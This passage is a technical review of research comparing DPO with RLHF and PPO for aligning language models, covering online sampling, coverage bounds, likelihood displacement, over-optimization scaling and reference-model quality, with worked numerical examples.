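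Swamy and colleagues favor the explanation that judging an answer is often simpler than producing one. A scorer judging a route through a maze only has to check that the route reaches the goal without crossing a wall, while a policy has to pick the right direction from every position. A few good routes might therefore be enough to learn the scorer, but learning the policy directly would take examples from all over the maze.

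Their hypothesis is that RLHF first uses the comparisons to find a simple reward, then searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards. Offline DPO searches among all policies, including those that are optimal only for complicated rewards. Suppose there are a million possible policies, of which 100 are optimal for a simple reward. In standard bounds for learning from a finite list, the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the list's length, so the bound for the 100 policies is a third of the bound for the million.

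The reward model can be a large network, since large networks often learn simple functions from relatively few examples, and the hypothesis relies on this tendency. Swamy and colleagues prove that, if the reinforcement learning step is exact, offline training limited to policies that are optimal for simple rewards would give the same policy as RLHF. The only practical way they know to impose that limit is to learn a reward model first and then optimize a policy against it.

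This resembles Shi and colleagues' argument that a reward can depend on a few features while its optimal policy depends on many. In both accounts, the advantage is needing fewer comparisons, so the gap should disappear with unlimited data. The gap has so far stayed at 10 to 12 points, but the summarization dataset may be far too small to show it shrinking.

Several experiments test the hypothesis more directly. In one, reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as reward models the same size as the policy, and larger ones did no clearly better. This supports the assumption that summaries are relatively easy to judge.

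In another experiment, the policy had an easier task: writing two-word summaries. With so few tokens, choosing an answer should be about as simple as scoring one. Online DPO improved the offline policy's win rate by at most about 1 point, as the hypothesis predicts.

A third experiment made judging harder by replacing preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a human-written reference summary. An accurate scorer would need to know the reference summary for every post, and a policy with that knowledge could copy the summary. Online DPO did not improve the score. A second pass of offline DPO raised it slightly, so the policy had not already reached the maximum.

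These results fit the hypothesis, but they also fit other explanations. There are far fewer plausible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a fixed dataset can cover a larger share of them and leave less for new sampling to add. In the ROUGE-L experiment, the reward model may have been too inaccurate to provide useful labels, since it had no access to the reference summaries. A stronger test would vary how hard the answers are to judge while keeping the reward model's accuracy and the coverage of the data the same.

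### Judging answers without being able to write them

Razin and colleagues' implicit reward model recognized valid routes through a network but never produced one. This result seems to contradict this explanation, and it does rule out a crude version in which a log-ratio can be used to judge answers only after the policy has learned to write them.

Swamy and colleagues come close to the crude version when they explain why implicit rewards are less accurate. They point out that DPO's log-ratios represent the values of partial answers, as in *From r to Q*, and conclude that learning those values is as hard as learning the policy directly. The route experiment seems to be a counterexample.

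But the route task is probably a special case. The value of a partial answer depends on how well the reference model is likely to finish it. If the reference model almost never completes a valid route, nearly all unfinished routes have about the same value, and the log-ratios need to distinguish valid from invalid routes only near the end. When the reference model often writes good summaries, different openings have different values, and the policy has to learn them, whereas a separate reward model only has to score the finished summary.

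The more careful version of the hypothesis could therefore still be true. It includes only two claims, that a good scorer is easier to learn from comparisons than a good policy, and that optimizing a policy against that scorer then produces a better policy. Both claims are consistent with a DPO policy that writes bad answers even though its implicit reward scores answers well, because DPO has no later step that optimizes the policy against that reward.

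Even a reward model that is easy to learn helps only when the policy sometimes writes answers worth reinforcing. If the policy never produces a valid route, there is none to reward. A batch of 25 answers has a 93% chance of containing at least one good answer when one in ten is good, but only a 2.5% chance when one in a thousand is.

### Current answers and old answers

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested whether the answers must come from the current policy. They used the IPO loss for both online and offline training. Instead of human judges, they used a preference model with 11 billion parameters to label the training pairs and later to evaluate the policies. For online training, they trained a smaller model on those pairs and used it to label new answers. This smaller model and the policy each had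 770 million parameters.

The experiments covered summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. Online training reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets and generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting model. The advantage was larger for summarization and helpfulness than for the other two. The researchers tried many more settings for offline training than for online training, so poor tuning of the offline runs is unlikely to explain the gap.

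Online training still differed from offline training in both the answers and the labels. To separate the effects, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, together with its label. Training on the saved pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, apart from small numerical differences. They then shuffled the pairs, which kept the same answers and preference-model labels but meant that the answers used at each training step no longer came from the current policy.

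Shuffling removed most of the advantage over ordinary offline training on every dataset except general chat, so varied answers and labels from a separate model were not enough to produce the full advantage. A small amount of shuffling did no harm at first, so the answers can be slightly out of date.

The pattern was weaker under other conditions. With a loss that trains the policy to imitate the better answer in each pair, the shuffled data worked about as well as new answers. Larger policies also narrowed the gap between shuffled and online training on two of three datasets. The gap between ordinary offline and online training closed more slowly.

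Answers close to the starting model helped more than better answers did. When both answers in each pair came from the final policy of an online run, offline training improved only slightly on the starting model, even though those answers were very good. Pairs with at least one answer from the starting model worked better. Such pairs resemble the first steps of online training, which may explain why Swamy and colleagues saw a benefit even though they sampled only once per round.

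Sampling new answers from the policy can help even without new information about human preferences. A fixed dataset constrains how the policy ranks the answers it contains, but training can also make other answers more likely, by an amount that depends on how the network generalizes. New sampling finds those answers, and the reward model can then score them. The data-processing inequality limits how much information about human preferences a method can extract from the data, but not how well a finite training run uses that information.

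The policies in these experiments were also far from the solution that RLHF and DPO share under ideal conditions. At that solution, the policy's log-ratios would predict preferences between its own answers. Tang and colleagues found that no policy, online or offline, ranked its own answers significantly better than chance.

The offline policies ranked pairs from the fixed dataset with about 60% to 70% accuracy, while the online policies were often below 50% but wrote better answers. So a policy doesn't need to rank answers well to write good ones. These results also make self-labeling look unpromising, although Swamy and colleagues found useful information in a DPO policy's ranking of its own answers.

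### Comparisons of PPO and DPO

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give a theoretical reason to expect DPO to do worse. They prove that every policy RLHF can reach from a set of comparisons also minimizes the DPO loss, but that RLHF cannot reach some of the policies that minimize it. The proof uses an example with three answers. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and the third zero. The only comparison in the data favors the first answer over the second.

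The DPO loss is then lowest whenever the second answer has zero probability. A policy that gives the first answer a probability of 0.1 and the third 0.9 meets this condition, although nobody has judged the third answer. RLHF cannot produce this policy, because the KL penalty for giving the third answer is infinite.

The example depends on a reference probability of zero, which DPO's derivation excludes and a language model's final layer doesn't produce. Suppose the reference probabilities are 0.499, 0.499 and 0.002, and beta is 1. RLHF could then also make the third answer nine times as likely as the first, if its reward model scored the third answer about 7.7 points higher. The comparison doesn't rule out such a score. Swamy and colleagues found that the two methods have the same set of solutions when the reference probabilities are positive and the reward model is unrestricted.

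The theorem therefore does not show that the methods differ for ordinary language models. It does point to a practical problem, because training may end at any solution that fits the data. In a small simulation with eight prompts and eight possible answers to each, Xu and colleagues found that DPO raised the probability of one answer from 0.11 to 0.23, although that answer was missing from the data. The reward model overrated some missing answers too, but PPO kept their probabilities low.

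Their experiments with language models included iterative DPO, which helps separate the effect of training on new answers from the effect of PPO. The table gives the main results.

| Task and measure | Before preference training | Offline DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue: score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safety: share of safe answers | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
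| Safety: helpfulness relative to a published model | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| APPS: introductory problems solved in five attempts | 38.6% | not tested | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContest: problems solved | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

The dialogue and safety rows use Llama 2 7B, and the two programming rows use Code Llama 34B. On CodeContest, the model wrote 1,000 programs per problem, and up to ten that passed the public tests were then run on hidden tests.

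On dialogue, iterative DPO with labels from a reward model closed about 60% of the gap between offline DPO and PPO. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers in 42% of comparisons with offline DPO and offline DPO's answers in 30%, with the rest tied. When PPO was compared with iterative DPO, the figures were 36% and 28%. Training on the model's own answers therefore seems to account for much, but not all, of PPO's advantage on this task.

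The safety results support that explanation less. Iterative DPO matched PPO's safety rate but left the model less helpful than before. The fixed data also mattered. In separate runs, offline DPO from a model fine-tuned on general instructions gave safe answers 55.4% of the time. Fine-tuning that model on safe answers from the preference dataset before DPO raised the rate to 71.8%. This supports the finding that offline training works better when the starting model is close to the data.

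On the programming tasks, test results replaced the learned reward. PPO used them directly, and iterative DPO used them to label pairs from APPS. Both methods had nearly perfect feedback, yet PPO improved the 34-billion-parameter model and iterative DPO made it worse. So some of PPO's advantage must come from something besides the scorer, such as how often it samples or how it updates the policy. Iterative DPO also trained on some answers the policy hadn't written, because the researchers used a correct solution from the dataset when the model failed to produce one.

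Tuning could account for some of these differences. A basic version of PPO reduced the APPS score from 38.6% to 18.0%, but Xu and colleagues reached 44.4% by normalizing the advantages, using larger batches and gradually updating the reference model. A weak implementation could also have contributed to PPO's poor results in the 2023 comparison. DPO's score of zero on CodeContest looks more like a failed training run than a limit of the method, since the model produced a lot of meaningless code.

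*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared the methods across many datasets and evaluations, and examined how better reward models and different training prompts affect PPO. Lambert bases his view that reinforcement learning is slightly ahead partly on this study and the one by Xu and colleagues. Such comparisons are useful for choosing between complete methods, but they can't show whether the gap comes from the scorer or the source of the answers, because offline DPO and PPO differ in both.

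The evidence suggests that training on the policy's own answers accounts for a large part of the difference between DPO and RLHF, but that the value of those answers depends on which model scores them. The shuffled data showed that old answers lose much of their value even when a separate model labels them, and new answers help less when the policy has to label them itself. A developer who keeps the DPO loss but adds a reward model and regular sampling can therefore recover some of RLHF's advantage, but doing so brings back much of what DPO removed.

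### DPO in recent training recipes

Most published recipes from 2025 that use DPO make it one stage among several, and they differ on whether the answers should come from the model in training. According to Lambert, the Tülu 3 recipe of late 2024 had indicated that some should. SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 instead took preferred answers from Qwen 3 32B and rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B, on the theory that the difference in quality matters more than which models wrote the answers. Lambert says in his lecture that Nvidia's Nemotron 3 combined DPO with another loss on a fixed dataset scored by a reward model, and that Liquid AI's LFM2 used a length-normalized version of DPO on partly new answers before a final stage of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. He thinks that DPO works especially well in recipes that learn from many teacher models, but that most labs have the engineering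 resources for methods with higher peak performance.

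## Whether the reference model still restrains training

RLHF and DPO both aim for high reward while limiting how far the policy moves from a reference model, but they apply the limit to different answers. RLHF samples answers from the current policy and penalizes the policy's divergence from the reference model on those samples. DPO computes log-ratios only for the answers in its dataset. If the policy starts giving an answer outside the dataset, the DPO loss doesn't include that answer's probability.

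### How a policy can drift while the loss falls

Suppose a prompt has a good answer, a poor answer and a nonsensical one. The data include comparisons only between the good and poor answers, and 73% of people prefer the good one. With a beta of 1, the DPO loss is lowest when the good answer's log-ratio is 1 higher than the poor answer's. Both policies in the table meet this condition.

| | Reference model | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
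|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 0.60 | 0.803 | 0.081 |
| Poor answer | 0.39 | 0.192 | 0.019 |
| Nonsense | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.900 |
| Average DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| KL divergence from the reference model | 0 | 0.09 | 3.83 |

Moving from the reference model to policy 2 lowers the loss exactly as much as moving to policy 1, although policy 2 gives nonsense nine times out of ten. If PPO reached policy 2, most of its sampled answers would be nonsense, and each of those would incur a penalty of 4.5, the logarithm of 90. RLHF could end at policy 2 only if its reward model scored the nonsense 6.5 points above the good answer. Policy 2's implicit reward contains the same error, with 4.5 for the nonsense and −2.0 for the good answer. DPO never computes the implicit reward of the nonsense during training, so it cannot correct it.

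### How much of the answer space the data must cover

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, analyze this difference in terms of coverage, which describes how well the source of the training answers represents the answers a policy might give. They assume that the reference model writes the training answers. They then measure coverage by the largest factor by which a policy could raise the probability of any answer:

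$$C = \max_{x,\,y}\, \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

In the example, a policy that always gave nonsense would have a C of 100. Let J be the value of the RLHF objective under the true reward, and let ε be the mean squared error of the learned reward on answers from the reference model. Song and colleagues prove that

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}) = O\big(C_{\mathrm{global}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big), \qquad J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}}) = O\big(C_{\mathrm{local}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big)$$

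C_global is the largest C among all policies. C_local is the largest C among policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model, so it is never larger than C_global and can be much smaller.

RLHF gets the better constant because its penalty guarantees that the trained policy stays within that divergence. Suppose the reward model's scores always lie between −R and R, so the average scores of two policies differ by at most 2R. The trained policy's objective value is at least as high as that of the reference model, whose penalty is zero. The trained policy's penalty is therefore at most 2R, and its KL divergence is at most 2R/β. In the example, scores lie between −1 and 1 and β is 1, so the limit is 2, which rules out policy 2.

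Song and colleagues also prove that DPO needs global coverage. If the reference model gives some answer zero probability, DPO can learn the true reward almost perfectly on all the other answers and still return a policy with an infinitely bad objective value. Like the theorem of Xu and colleagues in the previous section, this proof relies on a zero that a language model's final layer does not produce. But positive probabilities hardly help when they are extremely small. There are about 10^470 possible answers of 100 tokens, so the least likely one has a probability of at most 10^−470. C_global is therefore at least 10^470, which makes the guarantee for DPO useless in practice.

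The guarantee for RLHF is also loose. With R at 5 and beta at 0.05, it allows a KL divergence of 200, and Song and colleagues point out that a policy within a KL limit can still make individual answers exponentially more likely. The guarantee also depends on bounded scores, because a reward model that could give an unseen answer an unlimited score would let RLHF fail as DPO does. Developers commonly clip or normalize an explicit reward model's scores, but DPO's log-ratio has no comparable bound.

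A more practical test is to add the missing penalty to DPO, as Song and colleagues do in hybrid preference optimization (HyPO). HyPO keeps the DPO loss on the fixed comparisons, but also samples answers from the current policy and uses them to penalize the policy's divergence from the reference model. These new answers need no labels or reward model. The table gives results for summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge.

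| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so a divergence of 69 means an average log-ratio of at least 1.3 per token. HyPO reduced the divergence by 29% to 40% and produced better summaries. HyPO also kept the policy closer to the reference model than DPO did when training ran for five passes over the data. On MT-Bench, a test of general two-turn conversations, Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 8.10 before this training, 7.75 after DPO and 8.09 after HyPO.

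HyPO's win rate was still lower than those published for PPO, which Song and colleagues suggest may be because a separate reward model generalizes better. Even so, the experiment shows that restraining the policy requires samples from it but no separate reward model, though PPO uses both.

### When probability should move to unseen answers

Moving probability to answers outside the data can be correct. In the running example, answers A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose people compare only A and B, and the network treats the step from B to C like the step from A to B, so that its log-ratios are always evenly spaced. With a beta of 1, DPO fits the 73% preference for B over A by making B's log-ratio 1 higher than A's, which also makes C's 1 higher than B's. The resulting probabilities are 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529, which is the RLHF optimum.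 Training has made both A and B less probable and has more than doubled the probability of C, which was not in the data.

Song and colleagues use a similar example to explain how DPO can improve a model while lowering the probability of both answers in a training pair. (The rewards printed in their example make the unseen answer the worst one, but swapping the two reward weights gives the intended result.) They also simulated 100 answers, each described by 16 features, with 10,000 comparisons among the first 50. DPO and a reinforcement learning method both raised the probability of the best answer, which was not in the data, and lowered the probability of the preferred answers in the data.

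In a second simulation, 500 answers shared no features, so comparing some of them gave no information about the rest. DPO again moved probability to answers outside the data, but those answers had random rewards. Where the probability goes therefore depends on what the network has learned about how answers are related, and the reference model has little influence on this once training moves probability outside the recorded pairs.

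### When the preferred answer loses probability

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred answers while the loss also falls. They call it benign if the probability goes to answers that are about as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

Other researchers had attributed the effect to limited model capacity, interference between many training examples or long answers, or the initial fine-tuning. Razin and colleagues tested for it without most of these complications. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on a single prompt with one preference pair. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged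 over ten prompts.

| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens with a different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | None listed |

In the last row, the probability went to other spellings of "yes", such as one without the capital letter, so the displacement was benign. Displacement was catastrophic mostly when the two tokens in the pair had similar meanings. The researchers found similar results without the initial fine-tuning, and also with the IPO loss instead of DPO's.

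A simplified version of their theory explains how a model can learn "Yes" from a preference for "No" over "Never". Suppose the final layer represents each token by one number for how affirmative it is: −2 for Never, −1 for No and 1 for Yes. The model multiplies each number by a hidden value to get the token's logit. Training the model to prefer No to Never increases the hidden value, because No's number minus Never's is −1 − (−2) = 1, which is positive. An increase of 2 lowers Never's logit by 4 and No's by 2, but raises Yes's by 2.

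If the probabilities of No, Never and Yes start at 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, they end at 0.24, 0.004 and 0.76. The gap between the log-ratios of No and Never has grown by 2, so with a beta of 1 the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.13. Both log-ratios have fallen, but the decrease they share cancels in the subtraction, so the loss depends only on how much less No's has fallen than Never's.

For longer answers, the theory leads to a measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H(y) be the sum of the hidden representations from which the model predicts the tokens of answer y. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the score is

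$$\mathrm{CHES}(y_w, y_l) = \big\langle H(y_w),\, H(y_l)\big\rangle - \big\|H(y_w)\big\|^2$$

A higher score means the model represents the two answers more similarly. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each group separately. The probability of the preferred answers fell more in groups with higher scores, and it rose in the lowest-scoring groups. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other nor the similarity of their final representations predicted the effect.

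In the most worrying experiment, the researchers took unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, a safety benchmark, and had each model write two answers to every request. They marked a refusal as preferred to an answer that complied, and used a reward model to choose between two answers of the same type. Training was meant only to make the models refuse more often, but on the training requests DPO lowered the refusal rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates dropped similarly on new requests.

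For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so most pairs resembled "No" over "Never". Sampling the answers from the starting model did not prevent the problem, but training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores did. Adding a loss term that keeps the preferred answers probable also stopped the drop, but it increased refusals less than filtering did.

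These experiments do not include RLHF, and training an explicit reward model could produce the same error. In the simplified example, a reward model that scored tokens in proportion to how affirmative they are would also score Yes highest after training on a preference for No over Never. Exact RLHF with that reward model would then produce the same policy as DPO. RLHF might avoid the error if its reward model represented the answers differently or if other comparisons corrected it, and a KL penalty on sampled answers would discourage the shift. But likelihood displacement in DPO is not by itself evidence that RLHF would have done better. Razin and colleagues also note that DPO has often improved general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is often harmless in that setting.

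### Over-optimization without a separate reward model

In RLHF, over-optimization occurs when the policy moves toward answers that the reward model overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect with a "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They used its labels to train a second reward model, optimized against the second one, and tracked the gold score. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

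$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

where a and b depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data it learned from. The curve rises to a peak and then falls. Whatever the values of a and b, the whole gain is lost once the KL divergence reaches e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak.

DPO does not search for answers that score well under a fixed reward, so it is not obvious that it should behave this way. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether it does in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, using summaries of Reddit posts. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses, using seven values of beta for each. At four points during one pass over the data, and again at the end, they measured the KL divergence and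 how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to those in the dataset.

For all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as divergence increased. With weak penalties, the policies performed best after a quarter of the data and then got worse. Repeated training on the same pairs cannot explain this decline, because it began before any pair had come up twice.

A larger beta still led to a smaller divergence at the end of training, so the reference model does restrain DPO even without sampled answers. At the same beta, IPO generally ended closer to the reference model than DPO and was less prone to over-optimization, as Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues had predicted from their argument about cases where one answer always wins. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest and showed signs of over-optimization almost immediately, while the largest model was the least affected.

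Rafailov and colleagues found that the formula for RLHF also fit their win rates, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d fit about as well as the formula, so the data are stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than that they follow this particular formula. The researchers saw similar patterns with a Gemma 2 model and with Anthropic's dialogue data. They did not run RLHF alongside DPO, so their results do not show which method starts to over-optimize first.

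They attribute the problem to the fact that many policies minimize the loss, and some of them, like policy 2 above, give most of their probability to answers outside the data. In a small simulation, they trained a network on a single preference between two sequences of actions. After training with each of the three losses, the network gave substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

Answer length is one of the features in which real policies drift. The smaller models' implicit rewards tracked answer length much more closely than the larger models' did. But correcting the loss for length did not remove over-optimization and may have made it worse, so length cannot be the only cause.

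A developer cannot tell when the win rate has peaked by watching the usual training statistics. At any given model size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship between the win rate and either the loss or the accuracy of the implicit reward. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* reports a run in which the win rate was already falling while the loss on new pairs was still improving. A drop in the probability of the preferred answers is not a reliable warning either, because win rates at first rose as that probability fell. To decide when to stop, a developer therefore has to sample answers from the policy and judge them, which training itself does not require.

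### Whether the optimal policy must prefer the better answer

Yang and colleagues claim that DPO is equivalent to RLHF only if the optimal RLHF policy gives the preferred answer in every pair a higher probability than the rejected one. This condition fails, for example, when the reference model favors the worse of two answers by 9 to 1, beta is 1, and the reward gap is 1, which means 73% of people prefer the better answer. The RLHF optimum multiplies the odds of the better answer by e, from 1/9 to 0.302, so the better answer still has only about 23% of the pair's probability.

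Ideal DPO ends at the same 23%, because the gradients from votes for the two answers cancel once the gap between the log-ratios reaches 1. Continuing until the two answers were equally likely would raise the average loss from 0.58 to 0.70, slightly above its value before training.

In an appendix, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the substitution in DPO's derivation holds whichever answer the optimal policy favors. They argue instead that the objectives differ, because the DPO loss on a pair keeps falling as the policy's preference for the chosen answer grows, whereas the RLHF optimum stays finite. The DPO loss does behave this way when a pair's votes all go one way, but by the always-wins argument, RLHF's learned reward gap then has no finite limit either. Yang and colleagues are comparing RLHF with the true reward gap to DPO with only a one-sided label. Given the same split votes, both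 methods have the same finite solution.

Their claim that the gradient is small when the reference model strongly favors the rejected answer also needs correcting. The weight on every pair starts at one half, however bad the reference model is, and shrinks only as the policy moves. In the 9-to-1 case with a beta of 1, the weight on votes for the better answer would fall to 0.1 by the time the policy made the two answers equally likely. With a beta of 0.1, it would still be 0.45.

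### Slow learning and poor reference models

Slow learning is a problem for longer answers, whose probabilities can differ greatly. Yang and colleagues found that, under Llama 3 8B Instruct, the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one had a standard deviation of 46.7 across pairs. If this difference is −46.7 for a pair and beta is 0.1, the weight falls below 0.01 before the policy ranks the pair correctly. A theorem in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* implies that the loss on that pair would also have to fall from 0.69 to below 0.01.

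The same paper shows that this rarely happens. At its lowest validation loss, Pythia 2.8B trained with DPO on Anthropic's preference data correctly ranked fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly. Zephyr-7B-DPO gave the preferred answer the higher probability in only 42% of pairs from another dataset, while the exact solution would do so in 90% or more. Most of these errors therefore occur because training stops far from the optimum, not because the two objectives differ. The problem is not specific to DPO, since Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, scored 40%.

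Yang and colleagues estimate that 45.5% of the pairs in their training data violate their condition. The estimate uses an average reward gap of about 0.02, which under the Bradley–Terry model would mean that people preferred the better answer only 50.5% of the time. Stronger preferences would lower the share of violations, though probably not to near zero, because the log-probabilities vary widely. Some of that variation comes from length, since long answers usually have lower probabilities than short ones. Preferred answers tend to be longer, so a model that gives them a lower probability does not necessarily write bad answers.

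The quality of the reference model still matters. Yang and colleagues made the reference model worse by fine-tuning it on the rejected answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of the pairs. They then trained on the remaining pairs with DPO and with their own method, constrained preference optimization (CPO). CPO requires a larger gap between the log-ratios, which pushes the policy toward preferring the chosen answer outright. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

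| Share of pairs used to corrupt the reference model | Pairs violating the condition | DPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.9% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 56.8% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

CPO did much better than DPO in every row, so explicitly pushing past a bad reference model seems to help. But the corruption still hurt CPO, which had reached 34.0% with the original reference model, the full data and the same judge. DPO's results did not worsen steadily as violations became more common.

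The experiment cannot show that DPO departed from RLHF, because it has no RLHF run from the corrupted reference models. The penalty in exact RLHF would also have kept the policy close to those models. CPO does better because it optimizes a different objective, in which ranking the chosen answer first can matter more than staying near the reference model. A developer who wants to keep the original objective can improve the reference model before training or lower beta. In the 9-to-1 case, any beta below about 0.46 makes the better answer the more likely one under both RLHF and ideal DPO.
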